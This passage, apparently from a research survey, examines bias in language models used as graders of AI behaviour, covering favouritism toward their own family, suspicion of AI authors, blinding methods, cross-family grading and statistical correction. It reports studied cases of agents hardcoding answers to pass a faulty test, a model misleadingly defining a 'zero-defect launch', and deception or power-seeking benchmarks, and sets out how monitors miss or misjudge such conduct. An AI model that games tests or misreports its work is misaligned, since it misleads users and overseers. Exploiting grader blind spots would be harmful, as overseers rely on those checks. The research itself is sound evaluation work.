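The two OpenAI graders agreed with each other less than either did with Claude, so graders from the same developer do not necessarily apply the same standard. The published agreement scores imply that GPT-5-Nano flagged 50% of the sample as deceptive, Claude about 47%, Luna about 45% and Gemini only about 25%. Luna also flagged nearly everything Gemini did. Gemini seems to have required stronger evidence before calling an answer deceptive, and using it instead of GPT-5-Nano would have halved the reported deception rate,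 a far bigger change than any family effect in ODCV-Bench or *INFUSE*.

This disagreement leaves plenty of room for favouritism, and one result could be an example. Asad and colleagues tested three models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a relative of the grader, GPT-5-Nano. When the instructions told models to give false answers to questions about ethically charged decisions, GPT-5-Nano flagged gpt-oss in 98% to 100% of cases, more than the other two models. On a set of scenarios with conflicting motives but no instruction to lie, it flagged gpt-oss in 11% of cases, Qwen in 47% and GLM in 57%. Gpt-oss may be more honest under pressure, or GPT-5-Nano may judge a related model more leniently when the evidence is unclear. The Claude and Gemini verdicts on the 600 answers could help to settle this, but the researchers did not break them down by the model that wrote the answer.

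The prompt first tells the grader that it is evaluating "a different language model". ODCV-Bench also tells its graders that they are reading an AI agent's actions. Because both studies always describe the author as a machine, neither can show whether graders are more suspicious of machines than of people.

### Clear violations and doubtful ones

Together, these results suggest that favouritism is small when a violation is clear and larger when the trait is a matter of judgement. This is to be expected, because a small bias changes the verdict only near the cut-off. If the cut-off for misconduct is a severity score of 3 and favouritism takes off half a point, a run that deserves 5 still counts as misconduct, but a run that deserves 3.2 does not.

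ODCV-Bench offers a little support for this. The average severity of GPT-5.5's flagged runs was at most about 3.3, and its own vote would have overturned the verdict on 3 of the 17. Grok's flagged runs averaged at most 4.1, and its vote would have overturned 3 of 49. Gemini's averaged at most 4.2, and its vote would have overturned none of 35. But the comparison covers only three models and six overturned verdicts, and one vote can only decide a close case. It therefore shows where favouritism would do damage, but not that graders show more of it there.

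Graders disagree more when the trait is vaguer. In the mental-health study, the three graders agreed well on whether a crisis was present (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.80, where 1 is perfect) and poorly on empathy (0.24). When GPT-5 graded the same Bloom transcripts repeatedly, its scores varied a good deal, especially for self-preservation. But a grader can score a trait like empathy inconsistently without favouring models from its own family.

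The strongest evidence against the pattern of less favouritism under objective criteria comes from the software tests used by Pombal and colleagues. A program either passes a test or fails it, yet GPT-5 favoured its own family far more there than on medical advice, where many criteria were subjective. Whether a program is faulty has a definite answer, but the fault is hard to see. Favouritism may therefore depend on how easily the grader can see a violation, and an objective definition doesn't help if the grader can't spot it. Overwriting patient records is a well-defined and visible violation, whereas a motive such as self-preservation is usually hard to define and hard to see.

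The effect sizes in these studies also can't be compared directly, since some studies count flagged runs and others average scores on a scale. A fair test would keep the graders and author models the same and vary only the clarity of the criterion. Keeman and Keeman have suitable data, because their three graders scored all three families' replies on six qualities and a yes-or-no crisis flag, but they report the own-family gap only for the combined score. If favouritism depends on subjectivity, the gap should be large for empathy and close to zero for the crisis flag.

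## Hiding the author from the grader

Blinding means removing or disguising information about the author before grading. A grader can learn who wrote a text from a statement of authorship, the layout of the conversation, or the text itself, and each blinding method removes only some of these sources. Stronger methods change more of the text, so they risk destroying the evidence the grader is supposed to judge.

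| Method | What it hides | What still points to the author | Evidence it may destroy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove names and metadata | The stated author | Instructions, layout, style, content | Posting times and account history |
| Word the grading prompt neutrally | Hints in the instructions | Layout, style, content | Background needed to understand the text |
| Move the text out of the assistant's turn | The suggestion that the grader wrote it | Style and content | The order of events, if only part of a conversation is copied |
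| Mask phrases such as "as an AI" | Explicit self-description | Style and other clues in the content | True or false claims about being an AI |
| Change a few words | Part of the style | Most of the style, all of the ideas | Exact wording |
| Paraphrase everything | Most of the original style | Ideas, opinions and reasoning | Hedges, evasions and misleading phrasing |

### Names, instructions and layout

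Most studies that blind their graders only remove the author's name. In *SWE-DeceptionBench*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models for deception in software work, such as reporting that a failed deployment had succeeded. To choose a grader, they compared three candidates with human labels on 100 answers. They didn't tell the candidates which model had written each answer, but the candidates read the answers in full, so any of them could still have recognised its own style. Kimi K2.6 agreed with the human labels most often, on 94 answers, and then graded all 5,040 answers in the study, including its own. It labelled 99% of its own answers deceptive when a user had openly asked for help misleading someone.

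Metadata can also remain inside the text. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must be human because it had a date before 2022. When they changed every year to 2026 in 190 dated documents, the verdicts of Opus and two other leading models changed no more than when the same prompt was rerun. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's verdicts changed more, with 29 of those on who had the ideas switching to "AI". The software around a grader can leak information too. In an early run, a coding tool gave the model access to the account holder's email address, and the model quoted it when naming that person as the author.

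It is easy to word a grading prompt so that it doesn't hint at an AI author. For example, "Does this AI agent try to gain power over humans?" can become "Does the author try to gain control over other people's accounts, money or decisions?" Nobody appears to have measured how much such a change does by itself. However, a grader that hasn't been told that the author is an agent may misread the text. "I lost everything in the last reset" is a routine complaint from an agent whose memory ends with each session, but a grader might interpret it as despair or nonsense. A note explaining agent memory would prevent this mistake, but it would also reveal that the author is an AI.

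Moving a text from an assistant message to a user's message removes the suggestion that the grader wrote it, but doesn't hide its style. In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) asked models to pick out their own summaries, code and other answers. The models generally did this better when the texts were in a user's message than in assistant messages. One likely reason is that the assistant layout presents every text as the model's own, including those it didn't write.

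Some of this apparent recognition was a judgement of quality. Models tended to identify the better text as their own, so they were nearly always right when the other text came from a much weaker model and did worse than chance when it came from a stronger one. Blinding can't prevent this mistake, because a grader that attributes good writing to itself may claim another author's text even when nothing in it hints at who wrote it.

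Masking self-references is another method that seems to lack a direct test. If a researcher masks "As an AI" in the sentence "As an AI, I have no body, so I never tire of this work," the grader can still tell from the rest that an AI wrote it. Deleting every clue may leave nothing to grade, particularly in posts from Moltbook, where agents often write about their own memory and identity.

### Replacing two words

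*Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2026) is the most direct test of disguising style. Five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to DeepSeek-V3, answered multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles and gave a short reason for each answer. Each model then acted as a grader, reading the passage, the question, its own answer and another model's answer, and saying which answer was correct. The researchers kept only pairs with exactly one correct answer, and only verdicts that stayed the same when the order of the answers was reversed.

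A grader shows harmful self-preference when it chooses its own wrong answer over a rival's right one. The three larger models did this more than their overall accuracy would suggest. DeepSeek-V3 judged that it had beaten other models in 73% of pairs, when the true figure was 66%. When a grader's own answer was wrong, preferring that answer correlated with recognising it as its own (0.63).

An outside model, Llama 3.3 70B, then replaced two words in the grader's own answer with synonyms, avoiding very common words and words from the question. Graders became worse at recognising their own answers and better at rejecting the wrong ones. Mahbub and Feng give exact figures for four more graders.

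| Grader | Rejected its own wrong answer: original | After two synonyms | Recognised its own answers: original | After two synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 28.3% | 31.4% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

This small edit produced modest gains, but three of the four graders still chose their own wrong answer about two thirds of the time.

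To check whether the synonyms had simply made the answers worse, Mahbub and Feng had the same graders judge the edited answers in pairs where neither answer was their own. The graders' preferences changed much less than when the edited answer was theirs. Thirty paid annotators also compared 500 answers before and after editing and found no difference in quality.

It is less certain that the edit worked by preventing recognition. Mistral improved the most, although it had rarely recognised its own answers before the edit. In a follow-up on programming tasks, another model restyled the grader's code without changing what it did. When Llama 3.3 70B had written faulty code and GPT-3.5 Turbo had written working code, restyling raised the share of correct verdicts from 23% to 55%, while recognition stayed at about 14%. The edit may instead have worked by making the text less familiar, since an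 unexpected synonym makes a text less predictable to the model that wrote it, whether or not the model had recognised it. The check with outside graders can't separate these explanations, because the text was never as predictable to them as to the model that wrote it.

Across all pairs, including those where the grader's own answer was right, the edit raised accuracy for six of nine graders, by up to 5.4 points, but lowered it by 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3. Since DeepSeek-V3 had become better at rejecting its wrong answers, it must have started rejecting more of its right ones. Reducing self-preference can therefore lead to more mistakes overall for a strong grader, whose own answer is usually the better one.

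### Rewriting the whole text

Mahbub and Feng tried to remove every difference in style by having the grader paraphrase the rival's answer, so that both answers were in the grader's own style. Unlike substituting two synonyms, which helps, this made graders recognise their own answers more often and choose their own wrong answers more often.

Mahbub and Feng conclude that once style no longer distinguished the answers, graders chose the one they agreed with. A model whose own answer is B will identify an argument for B as its own and also judge it correct, and no rewording can prevent this without changing what the argument says. Style still affected the choice, though. When the researchers attached the grader's own explanation to the rival's correct option, the three larger models became more likely to choose that option.

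The reversal is weaker evidence against paraphrasing in general. The synonyms changed the grader's own answer, while the paraphrase changed the rival's, so the experiments differed in more than the amount of rewording. The grader also did the paraphrasing, and it may have weakened an argument for a conclusion it had rejected. A fairer test would have an outside model paraphrase both answers, which Mahbub and Feng did not try.

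Even a good paraphrase leaves the ideas in place. Desai and colleagues asked models to judge separately who had written a text's prose and who had come up with its ideas. Some of the texts were stories that people had written in their own words from a model's ideas, which amounts to a very thorough paraphrase. Claude Fable 5.2 still attributed the ideas to an AI in 98% of these stories. Opus 5.5 did so in 64% and Gemini 4 Argon in only 30%, so paraphrasing can hide the AI's role from some current graders. The clues in one story included stock plot choices and a stated moral, which a short technical report might not contain.

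Paraphrasing with a language model also makes every text sound machine-written. If a researcher puts human posts and agent posts through the same model, the grader may treat both groups as AI text. That would make the comparison fairer, but a general bias against AI text could still raise the rates for both groups.

Paraphrasing a text to hide its author damages the evidence most when the deception depends on the exact wording. In one case from Liu and colleagues, a user pressed GPT-5.5 for proof that a system had no defects. GPT-5.5 defined a "zero-defect launch" as one with no open blocking defects within the current tests, and concluded that the system qualified. A paraphrase might turn this into "no serious defects found so far", which is honest, or drop the definition and leave a plain falsehood. In both cases, the grader would no longer be judging what GPT-5.5 wrote.

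Hiding authorship by removing a model's reasoning can be just as harmful. Liu and colleagues count an answer to an impossible request as deceptive only if the model noticed the problem and still presented the goal as achievable. Their grader looks for evidence of this mainly in a separate field for the model's thoughts, so without that field it would struggle to tell deception from a mistake.

### What graders can detect when nobody names the author

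These methods would matter less if graders couldn't tell AI text from human text, and until recently they mostly couldn't. In *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026), 15 models classified 1,000 human texts and 15,000 texts that the same models had written on matching subjects.

| Release of the model acting as detector | AI texts it called human | Human texts it called AI |
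|---|---|---|
| 2023 to early 2024 | 82–84% | 13.0% |
| 2024–25 | 40–48% | 36.5% |
| 2026 | 6–13% | 3.6% |

The oldest models called nearly everything human. The middle group suspected AI far more often but was frequently wrong, and the 2026 models were right about 94% of the time. Models showed no consistent advantage in detecting their own texts. They got better at telling whether a machine had written a text, which is the information a generally suspicious grader would use.

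Models have also become better at recognising which model wrote a text. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), ten models tried to name which of the ten had written a text and did little better than guessing. A year later, the best models tested by Desai and colleagues could tell texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google apart, but seldom named the exact version of a recent model.

Deceptive prompts can make a model's writing harder to detect. *Can AI Recognize Its Own Reflection?* (2025) found that GPT-4 detected none of 25 texts that Gemini had written under such prompts, and Claude detected four, although both had detected nearly all of Gemini's ordinary texts. Newer models have since surpassed these, so the result may not hold for current ones.

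In all of these experiments, researchers asked the models directly about authorship. Desai and colleagues also had the models list their evidence before answering, which raised GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy by more than ten points on one of the harder tasks. A grader looking for power-seeking isn't told to collect evidence about authorship, so it may notice less.

Graders also give up their verdicts on authorship easily. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a paper from researchers at Meta, tested whether nine models would keep their verdicts on safety, toxicity, political answers and whether a text was AI-written when challenged. The verdicts on AI writing were the least stable. When told repeatedly that three independent reviewers disagreed, the models reversed about 71% of these verdicts, compared with 25% to 44% on the safety and toxicity tasks that used the same yes-or-no format. A false byline is a different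 kind of pressure, but these results suggest that a grader might defer to one even after correctly guessing the author.

### Why an unlabelled text is not a neutral baseline

Researchers often treat a text without a byline as the neutral condition and measure how much an AI label changes the result. This works only if the result for the unlabelled text doesn't depend on a guess about who wrote it. If the grader already treats that text as AI-written, the label adds no new information.

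Suppose a grader treats a text it assumes to be AI-written exactly as it treats one labelled AI-written, and does the same for human texts. Let *a* be the share of unlabelled texts that it assumes an AI wrote. Then

unlabelled rate = *a* × AI-labelled rate + (1 − *a*) × human-labelled rate

and so

AI-labelled rate − unlabelled rate = (1 − *a*) × (AI-labelled rate − human-labelled rate)

As *a* approaches 1, the measured effect of the AI label approaches zero, however biased the grader is.

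Suppose a grader flags 16% of a set of AI-written posts under an AI label and 10% under a human label, so the true effect is six points. The oldest models in the study by Yuan and colleagues recognised only about 18% of texts by 2026 models as AI-written. If *a* is 0.18, the grader flags 11.1% of the posts without a label, and adding the AI label appears to raise the rate by 4.9 points. The 2026 models recognised about 87% of the same texts. If *a* is 0.87, the unlabelled rate is 15.2%, and the label appears to add only 0.8 points. A researcher who ran this experiment on both generations would report that suspicion of AI had almost disappeared, even though the true effect was six points in both.

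The kind of text matters in the same way. The 2026 models mistook only 3.6% of human texts for AI. If the posts had been human-written, the same grader with the same six-point bias would have flagged 10.2% of them without a label, and the AI label would have appeared to add 5.8 points.

A study therefore needs unlabelled, human-labelled and AI-labelled versions of every text. The difference between the rates for the two labelled versions measures the effect of the label. The position of the unlabelled rate between those two rates estimates *a*, which shows what the grader assumes in ordinary use. If the unlabelled rate falls outside that range, the simple formula has failed, probably because naming any author has its own effect, as it seemed to for Sonnet 5.5 on Popov's human texts.

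False labels can also distort scores on a deception rubric. A current grader will often recognise AI prose labelled "written by a human", and may then infer that someone is lying about the author and flag the text for that reason alone. This would make the human label appear to increase suspicion. Researchers could help expose the problem by using both human and AI texts under both labels. They could also ask the grader, in a separate conversation, to guess who wrote each text, and check whether the results differ for texts that look plainly machine-written.

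### Blind coding in a study of cheating agents

Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, used blinding carefully in a large experiment, and their design also shows where blinding can fail. They put 1,260 agents, running on seven models, into teams of three and gave each agent a coding task with one faulty test, so that no honest solution could pass. A scripted teammate announced that it had cheated, announced that it had reported the problem honestly, or stayed silent. The researchers told half the teams that an auditor read their chat.

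Software detected whether agents cheated, so no grader's expectations could affect that measure. Two models from different companies, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7, coded what the agents wrote, including, among other things, whether a cheating agent had justified itself by calling cheating normal. The two graders did not see the name of the agent's model, the experimental condition or the instruction that mentioned the auditor. A label counted if both graders gave it, and if they disagreed, a researcher decided without knowing the model or condition. Another researcher, also blind, coded a fifth of the items.

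Cheating agents called cheating normal in 13.7% of cases after the teammate confessed and in 3.4% when the teammate was silent. The absolute rates depend heavily on how the researchers settled disagreements between the graders. If only the labels that both graders gave are counted, the rates fall to 7.9% and 2.3%. The human coder also found a difference, with seven such claims among the 56 agents whose teammate confessed and none among the 52 whose teammate was silent.

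The text could still reveal which condition an agent was in. One agent wrote that "per Agent 4, the team norm is to hardcode", which no agent with a silent teammate would write. The researchers also marked any words an agent had quoted from the teammate and told the graders to ignore those words, but the marks showed that the teammate had spoken. A grader that expected a bad teammate to make an agent behave worse could have let these clues influence its grades.

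GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the seven models in the experiment, and its style remained visible when its name was hidden. Ozer and colleagues argue that the second grader and the human decisions made favouritism unlikely. Their analysis also reduces the risk by comparing agents only with others running on the same model. If GPT-5.6 Sol was equally lenient towards its own reports in every condition, that leniency would largely cancel out in these comparisons, but it would still bias a ranking of the seven models by how often they made excuses.

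Ozer and colleagues do not describe hiding from the grader that AI agents wrote the reports, and the mentions of test files and hardcoded answers would have made it fairly obvious. A general suspicion of machines could also have raised the rates in both conditions without creating the difference between them. Blinding the grader to the condition is therefore enough for some questions, but a claim that AI agents make excuses more often than people would need human reports and a test of whether the AI label affects the grades.

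### When authorship is part of the trait

One objection to blinding is that a grader sometimes needs to know whether the author is an AI. If an AI writes "I've been a nurse for twelve years", a fully blinded grader cannot tell that the claim is deceptive. A study that hid every author would therefore miss a form of deception that matters a great deal to anyone asking for medical advice.

Researchers can hide the author from the grader and take authorship into account afterwards. The blinded grader decides whether the text claims a human body, family, career or life history. The researcher then checks the records and counts the claim as false if the author was an AI. The researcher should also hide any instructions to play a character from the grader and check for them afterwards, because an AI that writes as a nurse in a requested story deceives nobody. This method gives the grader's expectations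 about AI much less chance to affect the label, but it requires reliable records, which researchers lack for many accounts on Moltbook.

Some judgements are harder to divide. Whether a plea not to be deleted is manipulative may depend on the author, the reader and everything that came before. For such texts, the researcher can collect one verdict with the author hidden, collect another in a new conversation with the true author shown, and publish both. The rubric should list in advance the facts about an author that can change the right answer, such as the fact that an AI has never worked as a nurse. If the AI label also produces more flags on texts where none of those facts apply, the definition of the trait can't explain the increase, which probably comes from the grader's expectations.

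## Grading with other model families and correcting the scores

Removing an author's name doesn't change the style of the text, so researchers also try to prevent favouritism by changing the grader. In cross-family grading, the grader comes from a different model family than the model that wrote the text. Researchers do this in four main ways.

The simplest approach is to choose a grader from a model family that is not under test. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rewording or translating harmful requests changed how five models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek responded. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded every response, so no model was graded by a member of its own family. A person who could not see Claude's verdicts labelled 185 of the responses and agreed closely with Claude on which were unsafe (a kappa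 of 0.86). This approach stops working when a study covers every major developer, because no strong outside grader is left.

Researchers can instead average the verdicts of graders from several families. Suppose a panel has one grader from each of four families, and each grader flags its own family's texts four percentage points too rarely. The average flag rate for each of these families is then one point too low, so their ranking stays the same. The ranking can change if some graders favour their own families more than others do, or if a tested family has no grader on the panel.

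**Excluding self-judgments.** A panel can also leave out each grader's verdicts on its own texts, as ODCV-Bench does. Each model then faces a slightly different panel, which can distort the results. Suppose three graders would flag 20%, 15% and 10% of any batch of texts, and their own models behave identically. Without the self-judgments, the models' average flag rates are 12.5%, 15% and 17.5%, respectively. The strictest grader's model looks best only because the strictest grader didn't judge it, so researchers should adjust for strictness before they compare the models.

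Researchers can keep their original grader and have a model from another family regrade some or all of the texts. This is often the easiest check to add to a finished study.

### Regrading that left the rankings unchanged

*User as Code* (Bojie Li, 2026) compared seven ways of giving an AI assistant a long-term memory. Gemini 3 Flash wrote and graded the answers for all seven systems, so Li had Claude Opus 4.7 regrade all 7,700 answers. Both graders ranked the systems in the same order on both benchmarks, with kappas from 0.74 to 0.97. Claude's scores were 2 to 6 points lower on one benchmark and at most 1.6 points lower on the other.

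The unchanged ranking is weak evidence against favouritism, because Gemini wrote every answer. A grader that gave all Gemini answers five undeserved points would rank the systems in the same order as a fair one. Claude's lower scores could mean that Gemini was lenient towards its own answers or that Claude is a stricter grader in general. Li would have needed answers from another model family to tell which.

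*Taking the PULSE of Enterprise Workflows* (Ding, Ai and colleagues, 2026) presents PULSE, a benchmark of questions about the state of company projects. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna helps grade two of its 18 question types, and a program scores the rest. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 5.5 regrade 58 questions of those two types for five systems. Four of the systems ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and one on Claude Opus 5.5, so each grader scored answers from its own model family. The systems' rankings stayed the same. On one question type, which asks for a summary of a project's progress, Claude scored every system lower, by 9.2 to 15.3 points out of 100.

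The GPT grader scored summaries higher than the Claude grader did, by an average of 11.4 points for the four GPT systems and by 15.3 for the Claude system. If the GPT grader favoured GPT's summaries, the gap should have been larger for those, so Ding and colleagues found no sign of such favouritism. But there were only 28 summary questions, and the gap varied from 9.2 to 14.1 points among the GPT systems, so the 3.9-point difference could easily be chance.

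An unchanged ranking is also weak evidence that the scores are right. The Claude system's summaries scored 54.7 with one grader and 39.4 with the other. Safety studies often report a rate, such as the share of posts that show power-seeking, and a shift of that size would matter even if the models' ranking stayed the same.

### Letting a second model overrule the first

In regrading, the second model usually doesn't see the first one's verdict. *Chain-of-Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) instead tested an "auditor" that reads the first model's reasoning and then gives the final answer. The models answered multiple-choice exam questions with a misleading cue added. The cue was a claim that most people or leading experts had chosen a certain option, an irrelevant remark about that option, or the user's own opinion. In most pairs, Qwen2.5-72B answered first and a model from another family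 audited it. In the only same-family pair, Qwen2.5-72B audited the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

| Percentage of correct answers | Majority cue | Expert cue | Irrelevant remark | User's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B alone | 83.0 | 66.5 | 95.5 | 65.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, audited by Qwen2.5-72B | 83.5 | 74.0 | 92.7 | 72.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, audited by GPT-4o | 88.7 | 82.8 | 94.0 | 64.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, audited by GLM-5 | 57.5 | 71.5 | 93.0 | 89.0 |
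| Qwen2.5-72B, audited by Kimi K2.5 | 40.0 | 50.0 | 80.5 | 71.5 |

Wang, Lou and colleagues conclude that same-family auditing recovers only part of the accuracy lost to the cues. The clearest case is the expert cue, where the same-family pair reached 74.0% and the pair with GPT-4o reached 82.8%. The comparison is unfair because the same-family pair started from a weaker model. That pair still beat GPT-4o when the cue was the user's opinion. Each figure rests on only 200 questions and is given without a margin of error.

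The best outside auditor depended on the cue. GPT-4o was the best of the five for three of the cues, but when the cue was the user's opinion, it did slightly worse than no audit, and GLM-5 did far better. With the majority cue, four of the five auditors lowered Qwen's accuracy. Kimi K2.5 resisted that cue better than any other model when it answered alone (87.5%), but as an auditor it lowered Qwen's accuracy to 40.0%.

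It is therefore not enough for a model to come from another family, or to resist a particular bias when working alone, for it to be a good check on that bias. None of these cues concerned authorship, but the same caution should apply to cues that do. Before relying on an outside grader, researchers can test it by swapping the authorship labels on a few hundred of their own texts.

### Errors that all the graders share

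Cross-family grading can remove a grader's bias towards its own family, because the grader and the author come from different families, but it cannot remove a suspicion of AI authors that every family shares. If Claude, GPT and Gemini all learned from the same stories to expect AI to seek power, replacing one grader with another would not remove the extra flags that this expectation causes. The graders would also agree with one another, so comparing their scores would not reveal the error.

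Graders do share many of their errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimated how many independent opinions a panel of nine graders was worth, using

effective votes = k ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × r]

where k is the number of graders and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine graders and a correlation of 0.39, the result is about 2.2. All nine graders were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced less than one such item. About half of these unanimous errors came from wrongly answering "contradiction", a label that was correct for only 16.5% of the items. A shared suspicion of AI would look much the same, with "power-seeking" as the label that every grader gives too readily.

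Choosing graders from different families does not solve this by itself. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that graders from a mix of families still made correlated errors when given the same prompt. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), 14 models checked labels that other models had produced, and all 14 missed the same 26% of the invalid labels.

High agreement with people doesn't rule out a shared weakness either. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), graders agreed with human annotators about which answers were correct almost as well as the annotators agreed with each other, but the graders shared about two thirds of their errors. They rejected about 5% of ordinary correct answers but 25% to 29% of valid answers that differed from the expected one. Overall agreement was high because most answers were not of this difficult kind.

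Low agreement can also be misleading, because an agreement score can't distinguish random noise from a consistent bias. Dubois and colleagues simulated a case in which people and models agreed less than expected by chance. Agreement rose substantially once they adjusted for each grader's average strictness, so the graders had mostly disagreed about how high to score, not about which texts were better.

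Human labels are therefore necessary, and they should come from annotators who cannot see the byline, since people may share the graders' bias. Researchers can measure how bylines affect people by showing some annotators randomly assigned bylines.

### Correcting the rates with human labels

The statistical model by Dubois and colleagues can include people as graders and estimate an average strictness for people and another for models. The difference between the two averages shows whether models as a group are harsher or more lenient. To study authorship, a researcher could add the stated author:

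log-odds of a flag = baseline + grader + true author + stated author + (grader × true author) + (grader type × stated author)

The stated-author term measures how much a byline changes graders' scores overall, and the last term measures whether it changes model graders' scores more than human graders' scores. Dubois and colleagues illustrate their method only with simulated data, so they show how to find such biases but not how large they are in real graders.

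If researchers only want a corrected rate, a simpler method is prediction-powered inference. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives its basic form:

corrected rate = grader's rate on all texts − grader's average error on the human-labelled texts

Suppose a grader flags 18% of 5,000 texts. People then label another 300 texts, randomly sampled from the same source. They flag 39 of them (13%), while the grader flags 57 of the same 300 (19%). The grader's rate is six percentage points too high on this sample, so subtracting six points from 18% gives a corrected rate of 12%.

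The correction removes the bias but may not make the estimate more precise. If the grader and the people disagree on 42 of the 300 texts, the corrected rate has a margin of error of about 4.3 points, while the human labels alone would give 13% with a margin of 3.8 points. A refined version, PPI++, avoids this problem by giving the grader's scores a weight between 0 and 1. According to *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), the weight ranges from near 0 when the grader adds nothing to near 1 when it is accurate. In this example, the best weight is about 0.4, which gives a rate of 12.6% with a margin of 3.3 points.

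Jiapeng Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, found the same pattern in real data. Two OpenAI models and Gemini 3.5 Flash judged whether patches by 35 coding agents had solved 250 software problems, and tests supplied the correct answers. Li compared pairs of agents, usually an old and a new version, using test results for only 80 problems. The 95% interval for the difference in success rates was 14.9 points wide with the test results alone, 19.8 with the basic correction and 14.2 with PPI++, so the graders' verdicts saved very little labelling. Labels were still essential, because intervals based only on the graders' verdicts contained the true difference just 80% of the time.

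**Borrowed error rates.** Another method, described in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), uses human labels to estimate how often the grader catches real cases and how often it flags innocent texts. The usual correction is

corrected rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

Correcting scores for a grader's error rates fails if researchers estimate those rates on one author's texts and apply them to another's. Suppose a grader catches 80% of texts that have some trait, and wrongly flags 10% of human texts and 15% of AI texts that lack it. If 10% of the AI texts have the trait, the grader flags 21.5% of all the AI texts. Correcting with the human error rates gives (21.5 − 10) ÷ (80 − 10), or 16.4%. The correction removes the grader's ordinary errors but increases the effect of its bias against AI texts from 4.5 percentage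 points to 6.4.

Jiapeng Li tested correcting each new agent's results with the graders' error rates on the old agent. The correction raised the average error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points and increased the error in 59 of 60 cases. The graders' error rates depended on the author, with graders wrongly accepting more failed patches from strong agents than from weak ones, even on the same problems. A study of authorship should therefore collect human labels for each group of authors separately.

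### Mixed evidence of favouritism in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*

Jiapeng Li also looked for same-family preference, with mixed results. In a set of web tasks labelled by experts, a Claude grader accepted Claude's failed attempts 5.7 points more often than other agents' failures on the same tasks. It was barely more lenient than the rest, because all 15 graders, including one that was not a language model, accepted Claude's failures more often, by 5.0 points on average. A Llama grader accepted Llama's failures 7.9 points less often, which is the opposite of favouritism, but the average for all the graders was also 6.7 points less. A Qwen grader accepted Qwen's successes 10.8 points more often. These three results were the only statistically significant ones among 14 same-family comparisons.

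In a more striking case, from a set of customer-service conversations, GPT-4o's official score on retail tasks was 9.0 points below Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but GPT-6 Sol scored it 17.8 points above. The reasons GPT-6 Sol gave suggest that it was applying a company rule rather than favouring another OpenAI model. The company's policy said that an agent should not use a tool and reply to the customer in the same turn, which Claude did in every conversation. GPT-6 Sol cited this rule in 31.7% of its rejections of Claude's successful conversations and in none of its rejections of GPT-4o's. The official score ignored the rule. GPT-5 mini, also from OpenAI, favoured Claude.

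Combining the four graders worked well in the retail comparison because their errors differed in direction. Requiring at least three to accept a conversation reduced the error to 0.5 points. A majority vote gave no such benefit on the coding tasks, where all three graders too readily accepted failed work by strong agents. A panel would probably also do little to correct for suspicion of AI if all its members shared it.

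### A design that tests both hypotheses

An experiment can separate suspicion from favouritism by varying the true author, the stated author and the grader's family independently. Suppose researchers collect workplace messages that ask for administrator rights, some written by people, some by a model from family A and some by a model from family B. A grader from each family decides whether each message seeks power. It reads each message in three separate conversations, once labelled as human-written, once labelled as AI-written and once unlabelled. Human annotators judge a random subset without seeing any label. The table below uses invented rates and omits the unlabelled condition.

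| Invented flag rates | Messages by people | Messages by family A | Messages by family B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A, human label | 10% | 9% | 14% |
| Grader A, AI label | 15% | 14% | 19% |
| Grader B, human label | 8% | 10% | 9% |
| Grader B, AI label | 13% | 15% | 14% |
| Annotators, no label | 8% | 10% | 12% |

A grader's **suspicion** of AI is its rate under the AI label minus its rate under the human label for the same messages. This difference is five points everywhere, so suspicion is equal for both graders.

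The human messages come from neither grader's model family, so they show how strict each grader is in general. Grader A flags two percentage points more of them than grader B does, under either label.

**Same-family preference.** Same-family preference can be measured by comparing the two graders on the same messages, as Awuni and colleagues did, and allowing for strictness. Grader A is stricter by two percentage points, so it should flag two points more of family A's messages than grader B does. It flags one point fewer, so it favours its own family by three points. On family B's messages, grader B flags five points fewer than grader A. Strictness explains two of those points, and the other three are favouritism. Grader A's verdicts alone would suggest five points of favouritism, but the annotators' labels show that two of those points reflect a real difference between the two families'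 messages.

The annotators flag 8% of the human-written messages. Grader B also flags 8% when the messages are labeled as human-written, but it flags 13% when they are labeled as AI-written, so the AI label produces false flags. If the annotators had flagged 13%, the same difference would have meant that the human label made the grader miss real cases. Swapping the labels measures the size of the effect, but the annotators' verdicts are needed to show which of the grader's verdicts are wrong.

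The table also shows how regrading can give false reassurance. When every message is labelled as AI-written, grader A flags 16% on average and grader B flags 14%. A team that used grader B to check grader A would find a difference of only two percentage points and might conclude that the rate was about 15%, when the annotators' average is 10%.

Real effects may not simply add together. For example, a grader might be less suspicious of AI when the text comes from its own family, and detecting this would require another interaction term in the statistical model. Two graders are also too few to establish that every family shares a suspicion, so a full study should include graders from as many families as possible.

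### How many texts the experiment needs

If each label appears on a different set of texts, the number needed per group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

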